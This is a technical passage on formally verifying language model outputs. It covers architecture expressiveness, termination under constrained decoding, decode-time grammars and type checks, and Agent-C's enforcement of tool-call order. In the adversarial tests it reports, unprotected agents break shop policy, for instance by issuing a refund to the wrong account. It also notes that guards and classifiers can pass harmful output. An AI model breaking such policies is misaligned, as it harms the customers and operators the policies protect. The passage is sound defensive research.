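With N-bit addresses, each row has 2^N digits, so counting through every value takes 2^(2^N) rows. That is 16 rows for N = 2, about 4.3 billion for N = 5 and about 10^308 for N = 10. The transformer grows only polynomially with N because it compares addresses, never whole rows. (The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues gets the same growth from a Turing machine that counts with 2^N bits and a tiling puzzle that encodes its run.)

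A fixed-state model cannot access the row above, so it has to carry that row in its memory. If the memory has D entries of k bits each, the model is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. If an automaton accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than the automaton has states. Since the shortest correct text has at least 2^(2^N) tokens, kD must be larger than 2^N. For N = 40, the memory must hold more than a trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes.

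The advantage in the table may therefore vanish. A verifier for state space models needs memory polynomial in the size of the model. If that model is exponentially larger than the transformer it replaces, the verifier needs memory exponential in the size of the transformer, which is the amount EXPSPACE allows.

The two architectures differ more in size than in which rules they can express. A regular language is star-free if one can define it using complements instead of unlimited repetition. "Every b directly follows an a" is star-free, but "the text consists of an even number of a's" is not. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) proves that fixed-precision state space models with diagonal gates can recognize every star-free language, but not the language of texts consisting of an even number of a's. Hard-attention transformers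 recognize exactly the star-free languages. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) proves that soft-attention transformers without position encodings are also limited to star-free languages.

The exponential gap applies to specially constructed languages, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn them, and leave the corresponding comparison for softmax attention to future work. Someone who trains a state space model from the start has no transformer to convert, so the PSPACE bound applies to the model they have, though it may be worse than a transformer at tasks that require looking things up.

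### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, a language for verifying proofs, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

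The NP-completeness results in the table still hold, because they never depended on the hypothesis. They implied that the worst case takes time exponential in some power of the input's size only when combined with the hypothesis, so that conclusion has now lost its support. Whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time remains open. Even a subexponential algorithm can be far too slow to use. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, but it is already about 2^100 for n = 1,000.

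The EXPSPACE result proves the gap between hard-attention transformers and state space models of the same size without relying on the hypothesis. The space hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems in EXPSPACE need more than polynomial memory, so no EXPSPACE-complete problem is in PSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues also say that no algorithm can solve their problem in less than doubly exponential time, but this depends on other, unproven assumptions.

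### Rewriting a transformer as counters

Some transformers have a small fixed-size state. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses this to verify C-RASP programs. A C-RASP program can update a count without rereading the text, by adding 1 whenever the new position meets a condition. It therefore needs a fixed number of variables, like Euclid's loop, though their values can grow.

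Three counters, for instance, are enough to recognize balanced brackets. They count the opening brackets, the closing brackets, and the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The text is balanced if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero.

Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and use the model checker Kind 2 to prove that conditions hold for texts of any length. Their tool also learns programs from examples. Learning and verification together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The general problem is undecidable, so no tool can succeed on every C-RASP program, but the small number of variables helped, as it does in ordinary software.

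The method does not yet work on trained language models. Existing translations into C-RASP start from idealized transformers, so one can verify a program that behaves like a transformer on a simple task, but not GPT-2-small.

### Recall and hybrid models

A fixed-size state also limits how much of a text a model can recall. A token from GPT-2-small's vocabulary of 50,257 carries up to 15.6 bits. A memory of 4,096 16-bit entries holds 65,536 bits, so it can store at most about 4,200 arbitrary tokens exactly, or fewer than 2,000 arbitrary ten-digit telephone numbers. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so more of it fits, but the amount is still limited.

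The problem is worst when the question comes after the text. If a user asks for one person's number before supplying the directory, a model with a fixed-size state needs to store only that number. If the question comes last, the model must already have stored every number the user might ask for. A transformer can look up the number in its cache instead. The large counter relies on the same kind of lookup, so this lookup makes transformers good at recall but also makes the worst cases hard to verify.

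Hybrid models keep some attention layers to improve recall. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from 2025, has one full attention layer for every three layers with a fixed-size state. Their caches are smaller than a full transformer's but still grow with every token. If a model with GPT-2-small's dimensions kept attention in 3 of its 12 layers, it would add 4,608 numbers per token instead of 18,432. After 128,000 tokens, the cache would contain about 590 million numbers, compared with 2.4 billion for the full transformer.

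A smaller cache that grows presents the same obstacle to a proof as a large one, because an invariant still has to describe a state without a fixed size. Even one attention layer may bring back the hardest cases. In the large counter, only the search for the cell above needs a lookup by content. The other checks concern nearby cells or conditions that have held since an earlier point, and state space layers can handle both. A hybrid with a single hard-attention layer could therefore apparently check the whole counter.

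Local attention avoids this by reading only a fixed number of recent tokens. Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind, combines it with recurrent layers, so the state has a fixed but large size. With GPT-2-small's dimensions and a local window of 1,000 tokens, each attention layer would add about 1.5 million numbers to the state. RnnVerify, the tool by Jacoby and colleagues, failed on most queries for a layer with only eight memory units. A model with local attention can also recall tokens outside the window exactly only if its recurrent layers have stored them.

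## Why enforced safety does not guarantee a finished output

Constrained decoding avoids these differences between architectures, but its soundness proof covers only the texts that the loop returns. With the bracket grammar S → x and S → ( S ), the loop never returns a text if the model's scores always lead the decoder to choose "(".

### The two parts of every requirement

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Here a property P is a set of infinite runs, with blanks after a finished text. The proof builds both parts from P:

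- The safety part contains every run whose finite prefixes can all be extended to a run in P.
- The liveness part contains all runs except those that are in the safety part but not in P.

A run in both parts must be in P. The second part is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix has a continuation in it. If some prefix had none, all its continuations would be in the safety part but outside P. This is impossible, because any prefix of a run in the safety part has at least one continuation in P.

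For the bracket grammar, P contains the runs that write a permitted text and then end. The safety part contains these runs and one more, the endless series of opening brackets. No other permitted run can go on forever, because once the model writes x, it can add only a limited number of closing brackets. The liveness part therefore contains every run except the endless series of opening brackets. A mask enforces the safety part, but whether a run satisfies the liveness part depends on the model.

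Any grammar that permits infinitely many texts also allows a run that never ends. Because the vocabulary is finite, infinitely many of the permitted texts must start with the same token. Infinitely many of those must share the same second token, and so on. Every prefix built this way can be completed into a permitted text, so the mask never blocks the run. Only a grammar with a maximum length excludes endless runs.

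### What a monitor can enforce

This limit applies to monitors in general. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that watch each step of a program and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can't see future steps, so it must be able to reject a bad run from the finitely many steps it has seen, which a liveness property never allows. Such monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference, and a mask does essentially that.

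Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also suppress and insert program actions. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that all its output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. A monitor can meet both conditions by holding actions back until the run satisfies the rule again, then releasing them. For generated text, a program could hold back a JSON object until the model closes the last bracket, so the user would receive either the whole object or nothing.

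Ligatti and colleagues prove that these monitors can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property, meaning one that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, but not "the text ends". If generation had stopped at any prefix of an endless text, the result would be a text that ended. An endless text therefore violates the property even though infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy it.

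A monitor could instead add the missing brackets itself. But it would need a rule for when to do so, and it might cut off a text that the model was about to finish.

### JSON that ends in endless whitespace

JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, so a model can add spaces and line breaks forever without breaking the grammar. OpenAI's JSON mode restricts the output to valid JSON. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation page warns that if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" in this mode until it reaches the token limit. This probably happens because the model gives ordinary prose a higher probability, but the mask excludes it, and whitespace is among the most probable tokens that remain. To help prevent this, the service rejects JSON mode requests that do not contain the word "JSON".

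Microsoft gives the same warning in *JSON mode* and tells developers to check whether generation stopped at the length limit before they use the result. According to OpenAI, even an output with an enforced schema can be incomplete if it reaches the token limit. A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported the problem in a post titled *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*.

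*Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON* (rlouf, 2024), from the developers of the Outlines library, describes how such a loop can start. Suppose a line needs 12 spaces of indentation. After the 12th, a small model may give a high probability to a 13th, then a 14th, and never leave the loop. The developers fixed this with a grammar that allows less whitespace. This removes one kind of endless run, but a list or string without a maximum length can still continue forever.

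### When random sampling ends

An endless run matters less if it has probability zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model tight if plain random sampling from it produces a finite text with probability one.

A model can fail this test even if the end token is possible at every step. One of their examples is a recurrent network that can only write the letter a or end. Its single memory unit grows by 1 at each step, and the probability of ending is

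1 / (e^t + 1), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The probability that the model ends at a given step, if it has not already ended, starts at 0.5, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. These values fall so quickly that the total probability of ending is only about 0.702, and the other 30 percent of runs never end.

Du and colleagues also give the exact condition. Let p_t be the probability that the text ends at step t if it has not ended earlier. The model is tight exactly when some p_t equals 1 or the sum of all p_t is infinite. For example, p_t = 1/(t + 1), starting from t = 1, has an infinite sum, so that model is tight. The probability that its text is still going after n steps is

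1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

This shrinks to zero, but so slowly that the average length of the text is infinite.

Every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The vocabulary is finite, so the token vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention takes averages and the other operations are continuous, so the vectors in every layer stay bounded however long the text is. The scores are therefore bounded, and the end token's probability never falls below some fixed ξ > 0. The chance of continuing for n steps is at most (1 − ξ)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a more general test, in which the lower bound may fall as the text gets longer, provided the bounds add up to infinity.

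The guarantee can be weak in practice. If ξ is one in a billion, the proof allows an average length of a billion tokens.

A mask can also undo it, because it excludes the end token until the text is complete. Take the grammar S → x and S → ( S S ), and suppose that the model picks "(" with probability 0.6 and "x" with probability 0.4 whenever the mask allows both. Let r be the probability that the model ever finishes one S. If it picks "x", that S is finished immediately, but if it picks "(", it has two more to finish. Therefore

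r = 0.4 + 0.6 r²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and for a process of this kind the probability of ending is the smaller one. A run therefore has a 1/3 chance of never ending, although the same transformer without the mask ends with probability 1.

### Decoding rules that never pick the end token

Other common decoding rules can also make a tight model run forever. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this by constructing a recurrent network that always ranks the end token last. Its scores are bounded, so plain sampling ends with probability one. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling all discard low-ranked tokens, so they never pick this network's end token.

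Trained models also produced very long outputs. The team adapted GPT-2-small to Wikipedia text and had it continue 2,162 openings by greedy decoding. The model reached the 500-token limit in 38 percent of cases. Small recurrent networks had a limit of 1,500 tokens. With greedy decoding, one design reached it in 12 percent of cases and another in 1.5 percent, but neither reached it with plain sampling. Reaching a limit does not prove that a text would continue forever, though 1,500 tokens was more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

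For top-k and top-p sampling, the remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues change the model itself. At each step t, their self-terminating model computes a number s_t between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant, and sets

P(end at step t) = 1 − s_0 · s_1 · … · s_t

Each new factor is below 1, so the end token's probability can only rise. It is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1), which approaches 1. Once it passes one half, the end token is the most probable token and greedy decoding must pick it. With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2-small, this happens by the 277th step.

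In the experiment, none of the self-terminating model's outputs reached the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) suspect that the constantly rising probability of ending is to blame. If the training data contains "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl", ending is fairly likely after "boy", but its probability should drop sharply if the text continues. Their version lets the probability rise and fall, as long as it stays above 1 − (1 − ε)^t. This preserves the guarantee and gave lower perplexity than the original remedy.

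Both versions effectively give greedy decoding a maximum length of about 0.69/ε tokens, whatever the text is about. Neither can end a text while a mask excludes the end token.

### A repeating output as an invariant

Developers train current assistants to end their answers, which makes endless output much rarer. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) proves when a model that starts repeating itself under greedy decoding will never stop. The theorem applies to a model that reads only the latest w tokens. If its output begins with any b tokens and then repeats a cycle of c tokens, the repetition continues forever if and only if it is still unbroken after w + b + c tokens. For a window of 1,024 tokens, an opening of 20 and a cycle of 5, that is 1,049 tokens.

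After b + w tokens, the window contains only the cycle. The next c tokens are the model's choices from each position in the cycle, and after them the window has the same contents as before. Greedy decoding always makes the same choice from the same window, so those c tokens repeat forever.

The cycle is an inductive invariant. In the example, the condition is "the window contains one of these five sequences". Five forward passes can confirm that each sequence leads to the next and that the end token is never the top choice. Invariants rarely come directly from a released model's weights, without a mask, as this one does. It was easy to find because it describes a run that has already repeated itself, but it proves only that the text will never end.

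A grammar mask does little to stop a loop of repeated spaces. The mask adds the grammar's automaton to the loop's state, but another space between two JSON elements doesn't change the automaton's state. If the context window contains only spaces and greedy decoding picks another one, the state repeats and the object is never completed.

### Turning completion into a safety property

With a token budget of T, the requirement becomes "the text is complete within T tokens", which is a safety property. Schneider discusses a similar change for computer systems, where "no user waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property until the wait has a fixed limit.

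Cutting the text off after T tokens enforces the length limit but can leave the output unfinished. The decoder has to act earlier, because a prefix can't be finished once its shortest completion is longer than the remaining budget. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder called SWYB that enforces this condition. For each state of the grammar's automaton, SWYB calculates a distance d, a number of tokens that is enough to complete the text from that state. If K tokens remain before a step, SWYB allows a token only if the distance from the resulting state is at most K − 1.

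This example uses the first bracket grammar again, with the tokens "(", "x", ")" and "))", and a budget of five tokens, not counting the end token.

| Text so far | Tokens left | Tokens needed | Ordinary mask allows | Distance rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 5 | 1 | "(" and "x" | "(" and "x" |
| ( | 4 | 2 | "(" and "x" | "(" and "x" |
| (( | 3 | 2 | "(" and "x" | "x" |
| ((x | 2 | 1 | ")" and "))" | ")" and "))" |
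| ((x) | 1 | 1 | ")" | ")" |
| ((x)) | 0 | 0 | end | end |

After "((", the distance rule excludes a third opening bracket because it would leave two tokens in the budget, and the model would still need three: "x", "))" and ")". A model that always prefers "(" therefore has to write "x" and close both brackets. With the ordinary mask, it would use the whole budget on "(((((".

The invariant is that the distance never exceeds the number of tokens left. The proof is an induction:

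1. At the start, T tokens are left. The invariant holds if the grammar permits a text of at most T tokens that SWYB can find. Otherwise, SWYB reports that it can't guarantee completion.
2. Suppose that the text is incomplete, K tokens are left and the distance is at most K. The first token of a known completion reduces the distance to at most K − 1, so the rule allows at least one token. Every other token it allows also leaves a distance of at most K − 1, and K − 1 tokens are then left. The invariant still holds.
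3. When no tokens are left, the distance is zero, so the text is complete.

The number of tokens left serves as the variant, so completion follows for any network.

The calculated distance may be too high. SWYB adds up the tokens for each grammar symbol separately, so it counts two tokens for two closing brackets even if the single token "))" would close both. It also covers only stacks up to a chosen height. An overestimate can exclude texts that would have fitted, but it can't produce an unfinished one. However, the known completion must always be available, and top-k sampling might discard its first token, so SWYB adds tokens from the automaton to the model's most probable ones. It also uses beam search and raises the scores of some tokens that bring the text closer to completion.

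According to Collura and colleagues, TruncProof, another 2026 method, also accounts for the remaining budget but works only for a narrower class of grammars.

### How well the distance rule works

Collura and colleagues tested SWYB with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and a budget of 120 tokens. The models wrote JSON objects, SQL database queries, and drone instructions in a formal logic. Every output was syntactically valid.

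The table shows the JSON results for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage of 100 test cases. The team also gave three of the other decoders a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Decoder | Valid JSON, 120 tokens | Matches schema, 120 tokens | Valid JSON, 4,096 tokens | Matches schema, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 64 | 57 | not tested | not tested |
| XGrammar | 93 | 85 | not tested | not tested |
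| Guidance | 96 | 89 | 98 | 90 |
| Outlines | 94 | 90 | 99 | 91 |
| SynCode | 88 | 79 | 100 | 83 |
| SWYB | 100 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

The higher limit removed most of the syntax errors, so many of them were probably unfinished objects. It hardly improved the match with the schema. Collura and colleagues attribute this to the other decoders having no signal for when to start closing structures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with 4,096 tokens every SynCode output was valid JSON, yet 17 percent did not match the schema. A mask that fully enforced the schema would have prevented these mismatches even without a distance rule. SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema, which probably accounts for much of its lead in schema matching.

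The whitespace problem may also have affected the SynCode runs. Their average time roughly doubled each time the token limit doubled, from 13 seconds at 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096. Many runs apparently used the whole limit even though their JSON was valid, which would happen if the model kept adding whitespace after finishing the object.

On JSON, SWYB took 4 seconds per output with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.6 for XGrammar. Preparing a grammar took less than a second for JSON and for the drone instructions, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries.

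A completed output can still be wrong. With SWYB and four beams, 61 percent of the SQL queries Llama 3.1 8B generated returned the right result, compared with 54 percent without constraints. Without beam search and the score adjustment, every query was still valid, but only 22 percent returned the right result. Collura and colleagues explain that when the decoder considers only one token from the model and the grammar forbids it, the automaton chooses the next token instead.

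The distance rule can also make missing content harder to notice. Suppose a model is listing 50 names in JSON and the budget allows only 30. An ordinary decoder stops mid-list, and the program reading the output reports an error. The distance rule closes the list in time, so the output is a valid object with 20 names missing. If the schema does not specify the length of the list, a syntax check will not detect the loss.

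## Which properties of meaning and action can be checked step by step

A text can follow its grammar, end on time and still be wrong. For example, a program may use an undeclared variable, or an agent may open a customer's order before verifying who is asking. Constrained decoding can exclude such errors too, because its soundness proof holds for any rule, as long as an algorithm can tell whether the text so far still has a permitted completion. A stack is enough to check this for nested brackets. The check gets harder as rules move from a text's form to its meaning or effects, and for some rules no algorithm can do it.

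### Names that exist

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, had a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters write matrix multiplications in TileLang, a specialized language for GPU code. One program contained this line:

```
T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)
```

The line is grammatical, but the program never declared `ictensor_q_newQ`. A context-free grammar can require an identifier in that place, but it can't ensure that the identifier was declared earlier.

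Zhang and colleagues' solution, a decode-time grammar, rebuilds the rule whenever the model reaches a place where a name belongs. A program keeps a list, Γ, of everything declared so far. Once the model has declared three buffers, the rule for an operand becomes

```
operand ::= "A_shared" | "B_shared" | "C_local"
```

Each new declaration extends the list. For database queries, Γ contains the database's columns, and for the version control tool git, it contains the existing branches.

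The proof is that every name in such a place comes from Γ, which contains only declared names, so the output never refers to anything undeclared. This assumes that the surrounding program records declarations correctly and identifies every place where a name can occur. The model can still generate the wrong declared name. If Γ has no suitable entry, the system can fall back on the ordinary rule, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that name.

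Zhang and colleagues also prove that a finite number of grammars, each with a fixed list of allowed names, cannot replace Γ. To exclude every undeclared name and allow every declared one, the list in use must always match the set of declared names. Programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, so with only finitely many lists, two sets would have to share a list that cannot match both.

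When the grammar allowed any identifier as an operand, all 12 TileLang programs failed to compile because of undeclared names. With Γ, 9 of the 12 compiled. Larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters, also produced no working programs when the grammar allowed any identifier.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a grammar with open identifiers can give worse results than no grammar. The table shows results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 60 database questions.

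| Method | Correct results | Nonexistent columns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar that allows any identifier | 0% | 60 | 20.8 |
| No constraint | 70% | 11 | 22.9 |
| No constraint, with legal columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| No constraint, with up to four attempts | 90% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Grammar that allows only columns of the right table | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

The improvement over unconstrained generation is therefore 30 percentage points, and a better prompt achieves most of it. The low token count in the last row suggests that the grammar also left the model few other decisions to make. Still, neither the prompt nor the retries guarantee anything, and retries help only if errors produce a message. In CMake, a language for building software, 8 of the 11 kinds of error the team observed produced no message.

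Decode-time grammars generated 11 to 18 percent fewer tokens per second than XGrammar, the engine they build on.

### Types and other conditions on a syntax tree

The next step is to check that a program combines values sensibly, for example that it doesn't add a number to a piece of text. Many languages assign each expression a type, such as number or string, and reject programs whose types don't fit together.

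Unfinished code complicates this. Nagy and colleagues give the example `1 + myString`, which would probably be a type error as a complete expression. But the next tokens might turn it into `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. Rejecting `1 + myString` too early would block correct programs, so the decoder has to work out which types an unfinished expression can still have once completed.

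*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* describes a step-by-step type check for TypeScript. The check keeps a partial syntax tree with the relevant types at each point. It guarantees that finished programs are type-correct, though they can still compute the wrong answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, it excludes some valid programs to keep the search manageable.

That decoder enforces only type correctness. In ChopChop, the framework by Nagy and colleagues, users can write their own conditions on syntax trees. Suppose a model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and has written `1+2` so far. ChopChop decides what may follow in four steps:

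1. It lists the possible readings of the last piece. The 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one.
2. For each reading, it builds a description of all syntax trees that the text could still become. There are infinitely many, but a finite structure with loops can represent them.
3. User-written functions called pruners remove trees that break the rule. One removes trees with even numbers, and another removes trees with odd totals.
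4. It checks whether any tree remains.

If the model adds "+", the 2 is complete and even, so no tree remains and ChopChop rejects the token. If the model adds another 2, the text can still become `1+221`, which totals 222, so ChopChop allows it. After `1+221`, the model can stop or continue. After `1+221+1`, it cannot stop, because the total is 223, which is odd, but it can add another odd number.

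No algorithm can decide in general whether a permitted tree remains, even when each tree is easy to check. Pruners may therefore keep some trees that break the rule, so the finished program needs a final check. Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce type correctness and equivalence to a given program under a list of rewriting rules. ChopChop produced acceptable programs more often than unconstrained generation or a grammar alone.

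### Values during execution

Type checks don't cover errors that depend on the values a program computes. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, give this example in the language C:

```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

The first line requests memory and stores its address in the pointer `x`. If the request fails, `x` is NULL, which the program must not use as an address. The second line uses `x` without checking for NULL and divides by `num`, which could be zero, and no code the model writes later can fix either mistake.

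AGDecode treats the unwritten rest of the program as a hole in the syntax tree. It translates the written code, the hole and the safety rules, such as the rule that a divisor must not be zero, into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, to check whether some completion is safe on every path through the program. Maghera and colleagues prove that with a perfect solver, AGDecode allows a token exactly when such a completion exists.

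In one test, the model began a function with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is NULL. The solver accepted `arr[` later in the function, but rejected it when the team deleted the assertion.

Real solvers sometimes run out of time. When that happens, a decoder in conservative mode rejects the token, which keeps the method sound but can block correct code. In speculative mode, it accepts the token and relies on a later query to recheck the whole text.

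Maghera and colleagues tested speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks. Between 22 and 25 percent of queries exceeded the five-second limit. Rejecting a token took a median of 1 to 2 milliseconds, but accepting one took 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, depending on the temperature. A grammar engine such as llguidance needs far less time to check the whole vocabulary. The team does not report how many unsafe programs AGDecode prevented, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

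A query's difficulty depended less on the program's length than on how many ways the code could continue. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, a sum that starts with `i`, or a longer name such as `ilist`. Once the statement is complete, only one reading remains. The team therefore suggests checking at the end of each statement instead of at every token.

Pointers also led to dead ends. If the solver rejects `arr[`, the model can keep `arr` and continue with a test such as `arr == NULL`. In `*arr`, however, the asterisk comes before the name, so once the model has written it, the expression needs a pointer that the program has already shown to be safe. If there is none, a perfect solver would have excluded the asterisk, but speculative mode accepts it if the query times out. Generation could almost never recover after the solver rejected `*arr`. The prototype also cannot backtrack over several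 tokens, so it cannot fix accepted text that a later query invalidates.

AGDecode's guarantee covers NULL pointers, division by zero and uninitialized variables in a large subset of C. Its formulas do not include a full model of memory, so AGDecode cannot guarantee memory safety in general.

### The order of an agent's actions

Agents act through tool calls, short structured texts that name a function and its arguments. Whether a call is acceptable often depends on earlier ones. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that enforces rules about this order. One rule for an online shop is that an agent must identify the customer before it reads an order:

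```
if call t is get_order_details(order)
then some earlier call s is find_user_id_by_email
     and the result of s is the customer who owns the order
```

The full rule also requires that the search succeeded and that the order exists. In one test case, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent protected by DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, immediately opened the order and disclosed its details.

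Agent-C handles the same request as follows:

1. The model writes the call `get_order_details` with the order number.
2. Before the call runs, Agent-C looks up the owner of the order in the shop's database.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, translates the record and the rule into logic, and passes both to the solver Z3.
4. Z3 determines whether any continuation of the record satisfies the rule. None does, because no future call can supply the missing earlier one.
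5. Agent-C deletes the proposed call, and the model tries again. It can now search for the customer by email. If every attempt fails, Agent-C adds an error message to the context.

The invariant is again that the sequence so far can be completed, but here the sequence is made of tool calls instead of tokens. Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 finds that the record with that call added can still satisfy the rules, so every step preserves the invariant. Unlike AGDecode in speculative mode, Agent-C discards a call if Z3 returns no result.

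Deleting tokens and sampling again requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. So for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Agent-C checks each finished call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. The guarantee is the same because Agent-C still checks each call before it runs, but a rejected call uses more tokens.

Kamath and colleagues tested the agent on 115 ordinary shop tasks and 17 in which the user tries to make it break the rules. "Task success" in the table means the agent completed an ordinary task without breaking a rule, and "harm" means it carried out the forbidden action. All figures are percentages.

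| Model | Protection | Compliance, ordinary tasks | Task success | Compliance, adversarial tasks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 0 |

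The unprotected models had the shop's policy in their instructions and still broke it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card.

Task success rose partly because a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure, so preventing violations can raise the score by itself. Agent-C does little for tasks that are hard for other reasons. On 50 airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 43.5 percent with Agent-C and 42.0 percent without it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

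Full compliance means following the formal rules, which may not capture everything the shop wants. The authentication rule, for example, accepts anyone who knows the customer's email address. Some actions require the customer's consent, which the agent records by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The solver can verify that the agent called this tool, but not that the customer agreed.

Agent-C can also express rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it", but it cannot make the model follow them. If the model stops with the file still open, Agent-C reports an error, and the proof of compliance does not cover that run.

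Someone has to write these rules, though a language model can help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's written policy into formal rules, Qwen3-8B had the same compliance and task success as with the team's own rules.

### A learned score as the invariant

Nobody has a formal rule for "the text is not toxic", so filters for such requirements usually rely on a trained classifier's score. Control barrier functions, a method from control engineering, can turn this score into an invariant.

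Let c(x) be the toxicity score of a text x, and let γ be the highest score allowed. Define

h(x) = γ − c(x)

so that a text is acceptable when h(x) is at least zero. A filter can then allow a token only if

h(new text) ≥ (1 − a) · h(old text)

for a fixed number a between 0 and 1. If h(old text) is at least zero, so is the right-hand side, and therefore h(new text) is too. This is the inductive step.

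The condition also limits how fast a text can approach the threshold. With γ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, a text that scores 0.1 has h = 0.4. After the next token, h must be at least 0.2, so the score can rise to at most 0.3. One token later, it can reach at most 0.4.

Such a filter fails if no available token satisfies the condition. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) study when a safe move always exists, in a design that steers the network itself instead of filtering its output. They model the passage through the layers as a continuous-time process and assume that a controller can move the first token's internal vector freely. They prove that, for almost every choice of attention weights, the controller can use attention to push the last token's vector in any direction. The model predicts the next token from this vector, so the controller can keep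 the score h from falling below zero, provided that h is smooth and there is always some direction in which it changes.

Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others. Their theorem concerns the continuous model, whereas a real transformer has a fixed number of separate layers. The theorem also applies to almost any smooth score, including one that measures the wrong thing. For example, if the classifier gives a veiled threat a score of 0.1, the invariant holds but the user still receives the threat.

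### When an exact filter can exist

For some policies, no filter can avoid every mistake, though a better classifier might make fewer. Amer and colleagues prove exactly which policies have this limit. They define a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs and a guard as an algorithm that reads a prompt and a finished output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

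The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite text, as it can under plain random sampling without a length limit. An exact guard then exists if and only if B is decidable.

One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that decides B can serve as the guard. For the other, suppose an exact guard exists. The following procedure decides whether any given text w is forbidden:

1. Run the model on all combinations of prompts and random seeds, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.
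2. Give the guard w and the prompt that led to it.
3. If the guard blocks w, then w is forbidden. If the guard passes w, then w is permitted.

So if B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, we could decide B by listing them and correcting its verdict in those cases. A guard that blocks every forbidden output therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

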